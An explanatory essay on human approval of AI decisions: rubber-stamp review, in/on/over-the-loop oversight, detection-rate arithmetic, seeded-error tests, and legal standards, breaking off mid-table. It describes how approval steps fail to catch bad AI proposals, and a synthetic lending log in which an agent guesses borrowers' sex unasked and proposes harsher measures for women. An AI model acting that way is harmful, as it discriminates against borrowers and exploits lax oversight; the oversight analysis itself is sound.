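# Rubber-stamp approval and the trade-off between meaningful human control and throughput

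## Why approval by a person is expected to limit growth

Under human approval, an AI system proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it before anything happens. This is a common safeguard for AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and some plans for the long-term governance of AI would keep it for every important decision. Economists and AI safety researchers expect it to limit economic growth. Machines get faster every year while human reading speed stays the same, so an economy in which people must approve each important decision can move only as fast as they can review them. Whether that limit holds in practice depends on how closely people look at what they approve.

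### One proposal in a loan office

At an approval step, an AI system's proposed decision or action waits for a person to accept or reject it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example from consumer lending. A finance company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, to manage its outstanding loans. The agent reads each account's repayment history, drafts reminders, and proposes new repayment terms for some accounts. Where the risk looks high, it proposes sending the debt to collectors or freezing the account. A loan officer reviews about three hundred of these proposals a day.

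Suppose a borrower misses two payments. The agent predicts the chance of default and, based on that prediction, recommends freezing the account. The recommendation sits in a queue, with no effect on the borrower, until the officer opens it, reviews the history and the agent's stated reasons, and clicks "accept" or "reject". Accepting turns the recommendation into a decision, which the company's software executes by freezing the account. If the officer rejects it, the account stays open and the officer tries something milder, perhaps a phone call.

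A bad proposal can look just like a good one. To illustrate this, Darapaneni and colleagues generated a synthetic log of 6,000 accounts in which the agent guesses each holder's sex from the name, without being asked, and the guess affects what it proposes. At equal risk, accounts the agent had labelled as women's drew harsh measures 6 percentage points more often than those labelled as men's. The label was wrong for 902 accounts, and 314 of those drew a harsh measure. The fault is easy to find by auditing the whole log, but an officer looking at a single file sees only a late payer, a high risk score and a proposal to freeze. The officer would have to read the agent's reasoning to notice anything odd, and reviewing three hundred files in an eight-hour day leaves 96 seconds for each.

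### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person *in the loop* approves each decision. A person *on the loop* monitors the system while it works and steps in to handle exceptions. A person *over the loop* sets the goals and reviews overall results. The loan officer with a queue of proposals is in the loop. A colleague who watches the freezes appear on a dashboard and can reverse any of them is on the loop. The manager who reads the quarterly figures and decides whether to keep the agent is over the loop.

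Speed depends most on whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the causal role of people in AI systems, distinguishes the two by what happens by default. A person is in the loop if the process produces no decision until they have contributed. They are on the loop if the process produces a decision without them but they can prevent, modify or override it. If the loan officer goes home ill, a process with the officer in the loop stops freezing accounts and proposals pile up, while a process with the officer on the loop keeps freezing accounts as before.

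A person on the loop can also correct an AI system's output late. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who read the records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. The paper classifies the tutors as on the loop, although the students received the answers before any tutor saw them.

A credit decision may count as automated in law even if the lender has staff at an approval step. In the *SCHUFA* case, which concerned a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, this was because the lender adopted the score without adding any judgement of its own.

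Darapaneni and colleagues call in-the-loop control the strongest and the slowest. A person on the loop slows decisions less but has to stay watchful, which becomes harder over time. Review from over the loop can handle any volume of decisions but notices harm to individuals late. They advise combining the three according to the stakes, with a person in the loop only for decisions that exceed some value or affect especially vulnerable people. They consider it impossible for a person to approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. Singapore's IMDA, the government agency for information technology and media, gives similar advice in its 2026 framework for AI agents. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works.

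*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that almost all the practitioners interviewed saw a person in the loop as the current default, and many expected the next step to be a person on the loop. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. The exception was a defence project, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions and so rules out the move however good the technology becomes.

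### Proposals to keep AI a tool

Others want to stop that outward drift, at least for the decisions that matter most. In the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, argued that governments should close the "gates" to AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people. They would still allow tool AI, which is limited to assisting people and lacks broad autonomy to act by itself. Aguirre includes in this category a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than most people and does nothing else. Systems that combine two of the three properties are more useful and more dangerous, and Aguirre thinks they need major efforts to manage.

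According to the essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, general and powerful systems must be under "meaningful and guaranteed human control" to count as tools. Aguirre has two requirements in mind. First, the system must be designed so that people stay deeply and centrally involved in what it does and do not delegate the key decisions to it. Second, developers must guarantee limits on what the system can do with whatever autonomy is left. A guarantee here means a numerical probability that something happens, plus a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures such as the mean time between failures. Aguirre hopes to go further with formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can shut it down. In 2025 this was feasible for short programs and simple properties.

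Aguirre asks for a number for the machine's share of the work but not for the person's. A company could design a process around people and satisfy the first of the two parts on paper without knowing how many bad proposals those people approve.

Aguirre also wrote that most AI systems at the time had humans centrally involved. A year later, that was already a doubtful description of software agents. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of loops in which coding agents work without step-by-step prompting, and found human approval steps in only 36 percent of them. Those steps were concentrated where an action was destructive, touched live systems or money, or had effects outside the project, which is roughly where Aguirre would want them.

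*AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, presents a similar account as a scenario. Published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes research on emerging technologies, it describes two possible futures for AI by 2035. In the Tool AI future, developers build advanced, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that speed progress without replacing human judgement. The other future relies on decentralised and defensive technology. Petrini and Erkers drew on interviews with experts, including Aguirre, and the Foresight Institute offers the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. In a comment under the institute's launch post, a co-author recalled that people had seen the Tool AI future as a great but mostly interim solution, which would leave society free to build more autonomous AI later, when it was better prepared.

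Both proposals acknowledge that control has a downside. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases will take longer and calls this "a real cost", but one worth accepting because a cure is of little use to a society that has collapsed. Erkers discussed the trade-off between safety and speed in the Future of Life Institute interview *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025).

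On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He proposed an international agreement to that effect, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists Burnham's four guardrails, the first of which is that AI does what people want and that they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This describes a person on the loop. It would allow a great deal of AI activity that no person had approved beforehand, so it would slow the economy much less than requiring a signature for every consequential decision.

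### Why a person in every decision should cap growth

If a better model lets the finance company's agent work through ten times as many accounts, 3,000 proposals a day reach the queue, but the officer still clears only 300. The company's throughput, the number of decisions it completes per unit of time, has not changed, and the only visible result is a longer queue. The company can hire nine more officers, which is a good solution for a single company. It works less well for a whole economy, because every other company with a faster agent is looking for the same people, and the number of people competent to judge a loan, a drug trial or the design of a bridge grows slowly.

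Long projects face the same limit even when there are enough staff. A project that needs nine days of machine work and one day of human approval takes ten days. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes a little over one day. Making the machine a thousand times faster instead saves only about two more hours. Because the approval still takes a day, the project can never become more than ten times faster than it was at first.

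Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model on this asymmetry in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In the model, the cost to automate a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge increase, but the cost to verify the result has a floor set by human time and experience. As the two costs diverge, the constraint on growth shifts from intelligence to what they call human verification bandwidth, the scarce capacity of people to check outcomes and take responsibility for them. The resulting limit is called a growth ceiling, the highest growth rate an economy can sustain when some necessary input, here human review, cannot go any faster. Catalini and colleagues think this constraint can be eased and call for heavy investment in ways to verify more. They expect that an economy that manages this could grow very quickly with people still checking the results.

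Aguirre illustrates this with a slow chief executive in an essay on *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* would absorb power instead of granting it. The executive lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so the staff get through fifty working days, or about ten weeks of business, for each one the executive experiences. If every important decision needs the executive's considered approval, the staff must either spend nearly all their time waiting or run the company themselves, leaving the executive in charge only in name.

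An economy with people in the loop can still grow quickly, because the ceiling that human approval puts on growth may be well above today's rate. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a UK government document for policymakers, includes a scenario in which humans stay in the loop for most tasks and the economy booms. People can also avoid the queue by approving larger things. One signature on a lending policy may govern ten thousand loans, though the person who signs has then moved from in the loop to over it and no longer sees the individual borrower. The ceiling limits growth where a person must judge each consequential decision and machines would otherwise go much faster. How high it might be is a question for growth models, and the answer depends on something those models usually assume.

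The expectation that human approval will limit growth assumes that the person actually reviews each proposal. If a loan officer reads each file, questions the grounds and rejects what is wrong, approval is slow, and the lender can work only as fast as its officers can read. If the officer accepts all three hundred proposals in half an hour, the lender can run at the speed of its software, but a wrongful freeze goes through just as it would with no officer. This second case is rubber-stamp approval, in which scrutiny is so slight that a bad proposal would almost certainly pass. The two cases look the same on an organisation chart, and telling them apart takes deliberate tests. The limit on speed and the protection against bad decisions both come from the time a person spends on each proposal, so both disappear when the officer stops spending that time.

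## What rubber-stamp approval is and how to recognise it

### What would happen to a bad proposal

An approval is a rubber stamp if a bad proposal would almost certainly have passed too. Suppose two loan officers approve the same sound repayment plan, one after reading the file and the other without opening it. The borrower gets the same plan either way, and the officers differ only in how they would have handled a bad plan, which they may never have been given.

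A long run of approvals can therefore be good work, as when an officer reads three hundred sound proposals and accepts them all. An honest mistake isn't rubber-stamping either. Someone who studies a file and misses a forged payslip has let a bad proposal through, but would have stopped many other bad ones.

Deferring to a better judge is harder to classify. If the lender's agent predicts defaults more accurately than the officer, it makes sense for the officer to accept its risk scores. The officer can still check that the repayment history belongs to the right borrower and that the proposed terms are legal, which would stop some bad proposals. An officer who defers on everything is rubber-stamping, even with good reasons to trust the agent, because they would approve all of its mistakes.

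A manager who approves a whole category of decisions at once, for example by signing a lending policy instead of each loan, moves the scrutiny to an earlier point. The signature is not a rubber stamp on the policy if the manager would have sent a bad policy back.

Reviewers can also check for one kind of error and rubber-stamp the rest. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes officers in an armed conflict who approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic of the target and did not examine how the system had classified the person. This check would catch a target with the wrong characteristic but miss almost any other mistake. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a milder case, in which experienced software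 developers assume that an agent's code is correct because it passes its tests.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Organisations can easily count the approval rate, the share of proposals that reviewers accept. It depends on three quantities that are much harder to observe. The error rate, p, is the share of proposals that are bad before review. The detection rate, d, is the share of bad proposals that reviewers reject. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of good proposals that they reject. Reviewers rightly reject p × d of all proposals, wrongly reject (1 − p) × f, and approve the rest:

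approval rate = 1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose 1 percent of proposals are bad and reviewers wrongly reject 1 percent of the good ones. A careful reviewer catches 90 percent of the bad proposals and an inattentive one catches 13.6 percent. For 10,000 proposals, 100 of them bad, the results are as follows.

| | Careful (d = 90%) | Inattentive (d = 13.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals rejected | 90 | 14 |
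| Bad proposals approved | 10 | 86 |
| Good proposals rejected | 99 | 99 |
| Approval rate | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Share of rejections that were right | 48% | 12% |

The inattentive reviewer lets through more than eight times as many bad proposals as the careful one, yet their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. When 1 percent of proposals are bad, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one point. A careful loan officer with three hundred files a day would reject only about two more than an inattentive one.

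Even that difference could disappear if the agent got worse. If 7 percent of its proposals were bad, the inattentive reviewer's approval rate would fall to 98.1 percent, matching the careful reviewer's earlier rate. About 600 bad proposals in every 10,000 would then get through, up from 86.

A low approval rate isn't reassuring either. A reviewer who rejects every tenth proposal without opening it approves 90 percent and looks strict, but also approves 90 percent of the bad ones. A rejection is evidence that a proposal is bad only if d is higher than f.

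The approval rate becomes useful once someone knows roughly what share of proposals are bad. Reviewers cannot have rejected more bad proposals than they rejected in total, so the share of bad proposals they reject, d, is at most (1 − approval rate) / p, where p is the share of all proposals that are bad. If an independent audit finds that 5 percent of proposals are bad, reviewers who approve 99.9 percent must be missing at least 98 percent of the bad ones. Usually nobody knows p. Lemley and Sampat (2008) ran into this problem in *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate*, a study of the US patent office, which grants most of the applications it receives. They concluded that the office blocked enough applications not to be a rubber stamp, but they could not say whether it granted too many without knowing how many deserved a patent.

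### Better tests

Some flaws in an approval step can be found before anyone collects data. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* proposes asking whether the reviewer can recognise that the system has got something wrong, and whether there is a clear way to put it right. In its example, a university employee sees an AI summary of a student's message and can approve, edit or refer the suggested response. If the summary leaves out something important, the employee has no way to notice. The approval step is inadequate if the answer to either question is no, but answering yes to both shows only that the reviewer is able to catch errors, not that they do.

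A tester can measure how often reviewers catch bad proposals by placing seeded errors, which are known bad items, in the review stream. Each one should be rejected, so the share that reviewers reject is a direct estimate of d. Seeding is also faster than auditing. If 1 percent of proposals are bad, an auditor must recheck about 2,000 to find 20 bad ones, while a tester can plant 20 in a week. The careful reviewer in the table would catch about 18 of those 20, and the inattentive one about 3.

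*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol of this kind for AI judgement in science, and its steps would suit human reviewers too. The tester works out the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known change. The tester then compares performance under neutral instructions and under an explicit instruction to audit. A reviewer who finds the error only when told to look has the skill but doesn't normally use it.

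Seeded errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, or reviewers learn to recognise them, the estimate of d will be too high. A lender that planted only arithmetic mistakes would learn little about whether its officers notice when an agent guesses borrowers' sex from their names.

A short review time is another clue, because nobody can scrutinise a document in less time than it takes to read the relevant parts. Some of the best evidence comes from *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), which analysed about 33,500 reviews of search-warrant applications in Utah from 2017 to 2020. A police officer submits a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it justifies a search. The state's electronic system records when the judge opens the application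 and when they decide. Judges approved 93 percent of applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually. The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds, and one in ten took less than a minute.

The median affidavit had 979 words, which take about four minutes to read at the average adult speed of 238 words a minute. Roughly half of a typical affidavit is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and other material besides the facts. The facts alone had a median length of 465 words, which take about two minutes to read. A typical approval therefore leaves enough time to read the facts, but little time to think about them. Extreme cases are harder to defend. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night, on an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words. Reading all of it in that time would have required about 3,500 words a minute.

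A review can be too short for the reviewer to have read the material, but a longer review doesn't show that they read it. Utah's recorded times are upper limits, because the clock keeps running if a judge opens an application and then answers the phone. Utah's judiciary disputes the study's data and methods, and says the average review in its own data took about 12 minutes, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). An average of 12 minutes does not by itself contradict a median of three, because a few very long reviews pull the average up. The study's own average, with the most extreme cases removed, was about nine minutes.

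Review can be faster without being worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an AI agent's work. With a redesigned display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy barely changed. A reviewer's confidence is therefore also a poor sign of scrutiny.

Careful reviewers should also take longer on harder items. Among approved warrants in Utah, the correlation between an affidavit's length and the time judges spent on it was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), de Figueiredo says this "suggests they are only doing a perfunctory reading".

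I'd put it more weakly.

The correlation is fragile because a few applications left open for hours can obscure it, and the longest approval in the data lasted 43 hours. Once the researchers controlled for the judge, the type of warrant, the time and the place, every 600 extra words was associated with about one extra minute of approval time. Affidavits in vice cases were about twice as long as those in motor-vehicle cases, and judges took about twice as long to approve them. Length is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a short, misleading file can be harder to judge than a long, honest one.

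The difference in review time between approvals and denials is more informative. The median denial took 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as the median approval. In principle a denial could be quicker, because one missing element is enough to refuse a warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues think the pattern fits judges who expect to approve a warrant and do so quickly if everything looks normal.

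Another test is whether rejections turn out to be correct. In the table, 48 percent of the careful reviewer's rejections were right, compared with 12 percent of the inattentive reviewer's. But a reviewer who rejects only the most blatant cases may be right every time and still miss nearly all the cases that should be rejected. The test also requires records of rejected cases. The Utah researchers could not obtain the denied affidavits, which the state's agencies appear to delete within months.

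Reviewers who reject too much are also a problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some overseers to reject correct work with confidence, but did not make them miss errors. This was not visible in a single accuracy score, so testers need to measure d and f separately. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the statistics.

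Darapaneni and colleagues recommend auditing a sample of approvals and requiring reviewers to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. The Utah researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with very thin grounds. They also read 40 that judges had approved within a minute. One, approved in 39 seconds, allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone without identifying its owner.

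Comparing reviewers can reveal problems without an audit. Some Utah judges approved nearly every application while others approved less than 80 percent, and within one district the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Such gaps suggest that some judges are too lenient or others too strict, but they don't show which. The comparison also assumes that reviewers get similar cases, and Utah police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. Lemley and Sampat found that more experienced patent examiners granted more patents, as did examiners who cited less earlier technology. Experience may have made examiners better at spotting good applications, or just more used to granting patents.

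### Hard cases

If an AI system never makes a bad proposal, its reviewer has nothing to detect, so d cannot be calculated and skimming does no harm. The reviewer may still be a rubber stamp, because the definition depends on what would happen if a bad proposal arrived. A seeded error would show whether the reviewer is one. In practice, nobody can be confident that a system never errs unless someone has been checking it, and an update may change how it behaves.

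Suppose a doctor writes a rule for renewing repeat prescriptions, an AI system picks out the requests that meet it, and she signs two hundred at once. She thought the rule through, so she has not rubber-stamped it. But the system may include a patient who doesn't fit the rule, perhaps because of a recent change in kidney function. Unless someone checks for such errors, she is rubber-stamping the system's sorting. Similarly, judges in Utah sometimes receive several applications from police that differ only in the suspect's name. A judge can reasonably read the second much faster than the first, provided the judge confirms that the rest is the same.

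A reviewer who catches nothing may still do some good if people prepare their proposals more carefully because they expect someone to read them. This deterrence lowers p but leaves d at zero. The reviewer is still a rubber stamp, because any bad proposal would still pass. The benefit also depends on a false belief, which is hard to sustain among people who submit proposals regularly. The Utah officers, for example, knew their judges well enough to wait for the lenient ones.

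### A court that approves almost everything

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a US court that rules in secret on government requests for surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it received 33,900 requests and denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97 percent. Critics in Congress, the press and law schools took this as a sign that the court was a rubber stamp. If even 1 percent of the requests were bad, the judges denied at most about 3 percent of the bad ones.

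Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, replied that the government has little reason to file requests it expects to lose. Applications take time and put the government's reputation at stake, and after thousands of them its lawyers can predict what the judges will accept. The government also submits a draft first, and a staff lawyer writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The lawyer then tells the government which way the judge is leaning, and the government can add facts, narrow the request or drop it. Clarke pointed out that courts approve ordinary criminal wiretaps at almost the same rate, though he conceded that critics could credibly call that process a rubber stamp too.

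Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge at the time, reported in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that 24.4 percent of matters over three months had undergone substantive changes at this hidden stage because of the court's questions or actions. Walton acknowledged that deciding which changes were substantial, and whether the court alone had caused them, could be a "judgment call".

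The two ways of counting still give very different results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified the orders in eight of them. Of the 257 proposed applications, a count that also covers physical searches, it granted 157 (61 percent) unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. The approval rate for final applications is a poor measure of the court's scrutiny because much of that scrutiny happens before the final filing.

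Neither count shows how many bad requests the court approved, but a later audit gives some reason for concern. The FBI's Woods Procedures require agents to document the support for every factual claim in an application. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed 29 approved applications and found breaches of these rules in all of them. The department then notified the court of 209 errors, four of which it considered material. WRVO reported that an earlier investigation had found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's application to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

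A judge would have struggled to find many of these errors by spending more time on the application or reading it more carefully, because the documents needed to check the claims were in the FBI's files. The court may scrutinise legal arguments closely and still miss most false statements of fact if judges cannot see the evidence behind them.

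## What makes human control meaningful

Human control is meaningful when a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. The surveillance court's judges met only part of this definition, because they had the authority to refuse an application but not the evidence to check its facts. Diplomats, philosophers and legislators have written their own versions, which differ on who must have control, when, and whether anyone has to catch a mistake.

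### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Article 36, a British campaign group, used it for the principle that people should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) found wide agreement on the principle among governments and scholars, but no detailed theory of what it required.

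The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise judgement without controlling what happens next. For example, a naval commander who has studied the threat may switch on a ship's automatic guns, which then fire at incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot. The commander has used judgement, but it is debatable whether they control the individual shots. "Appropriate" also sets no fixed level, and US diplomats have argued at the United Nations that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. "Meaningful" is vague too, but it implies a minimum, whereas the appropriate level could sometimes be very low.

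Neither wording settles whether a person must approve each attack. Some writers, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, think an operator must decide on every attack shortly before it begins. Roorda, who has written on NATO's targeting procedures, thinks a commander who follows them properly has enough control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Only Asaro's rule would limit attacks to the pace of human decisions.

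### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to philosophical work on moral responsibility to supply the missing theory. Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of its users' decision process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

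The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, including the people and procedures around the machine, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if circumstances were different. For example, if children were present at a target, the system would have to register them and the attack would have to stop. A system can fail this test even when it gives the right answer. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs contained some, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

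The definition of rubber-stamp approval likewise depends on what would happen to a bad proposal. But tracking is a property of the whole system, so a lender with an inattentive loan officer could still meet the tracking condition if its software responded to the right things without the officer's help.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

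The responsible person can be far from the event and may have made the crucial choice much earlier. A drunk driver who cannot avoid a crash is still responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore agree with Roorda that control does not always require an operator to approve each attack. But they doubt that commanders can yet exercise control from a distance, because a commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in the place where it is used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off in time.

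On their account, people can also gain control by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has a separate lane. This adds no time to each decision, but someone has to build the lane.

### What the overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer achieves this if and only if they meet four conditions.

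*Causal power* means being able to make a relevant difference. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or the workplace ignores their objections. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it. *Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it out. An exhausted person may lack it, and so may a well-rested person if the job is too dull for anyone to stay focused on. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight.

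The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because this depends on the setting. Competence and time affect whether the conditions are met, but are not conditions themselves. An overseer with only a few seconds may not learn enough to act, or may not be able to act in time.

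An officer who approves a file without opening it is a difficult case for this account. On a literal reading, the officer is not responsible for the result, because they don't know what is in the file and so lack epistemic access. Tracing gives the more sensible answer that an officer who had time to read the file is responsible for choosing not to. If the lender allowed only 96 seconds for each file, whoever set that quota shares the responsibility.

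Employers have some influence over intentions too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, suggests that a motivating, satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, though such a job cannot stop someone who means harm.

### Legal tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company cannot avoid the rule by having someone sign off on every decision. EU regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

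In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber 825 million euros for breaking the GDPR. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers suspected of fraud, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The regulator found that Uber had not properly informed drivers or given them adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal.

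The UK has relaxed its version of this rule. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards, in effect since 5 February 2026. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR (formally still *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful", but it requires people applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal data.

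A British lender that fails this test can usually still use the decision, but it must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. These entitle the borrower to be told about the decision, comment on it, have a person intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator on what counts as meaningful human involvement. A person should review the decision before it takes effect, while they can still change it. They need the authority to alter it, the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and the relevant data, which they must take into account. These requirements apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system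 flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is proportionate, overseers must be able to:

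- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these rules, but little about the overseer's intentions. They also point out that Article 14's list mentions the system's output but not its input.

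Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For these, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

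### Three purposes of approval

People want human approval for at least three reasons: to make someone responsible for a decision, to treat the affected person fairly, and to prevent harm. A procedure can achieve one of these aims and fail at another.

To be responsible, a person must have been able to know better and act differently, but they need not have done so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it, so both tracking and tracing are satisfied. The commander is clearly to blame, but the unlawful attack still happens. Similarly, under Sterz and colleagues' formula, a reviewer at an approval step who has power, knowledge and self-control but doesn't care is fully responsible, yet may reject no bad proposals.

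Some approval steps seem to exist mainly to assign responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a 2015 Tesla proposal that drivers approve each automatic lane change by operating the turn signal. A driver who signals without looking has approved the lane change but has not made it any safer.

Fair treatment depends on what the affected person can find out, say and challenge. Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and the lender tells every borrower how to contest the result. Twenty of the wrongly treated borrowers contest theirs, and a careful officer corrects 18 of those decisions. The lender has given everyone a fair chance to object, but 82 wrong decisions stand, and the 18 borrowers whose decisions were corrected may already have lost access to their accounts for a while.

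A hidden check that blocked 95 of the 100 wrong decisions in advance would prevent most of the harm, but the other five borrowers would have no explanation and nobody to appeal to. The rule behind Uber's fine protects people's interest in being heard. Even a driver who had committed fraud was entitled to a decision not made by software alone.

Only the purpose of preventing harm requires a high detection rate. The share of all decisions that are bad and get through is p × (1 − d), where p is the error rate and d the detection rate. A reviewer who is trained, authorised and well-meaning, and who looks at the relevant data every time, might still catch only 13.6 percent of bad proposals. That reviewer could meet all the ICO's criteria, because none of them concerns how many bad proposals the reviewer catches.

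Pursuing one purpose can also interfere with another. An organisation may require reviewers to write a report whenever they overrule the system, so that it has a record of who decided what and why. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who doubt they could justify an override may avoid making one. In that case, the requirement would improve the record but lower the detection rate.

### A reviewer with only a score, and a designer with no cases

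Two borderline cases show how far the accounts differ. In the first, a loan officer may refuse any proposed freeze, but the screen shows only the system's confidence, say 92 percent. In the second, a designer writes the rules for freezing accounts and never sees an individual borrower. Applying the accounts to each gives these results:

| Account | Officer who sees only a score | Designer who sees no cases |
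|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Control depends mostly on the software and on other people | Can be enough |
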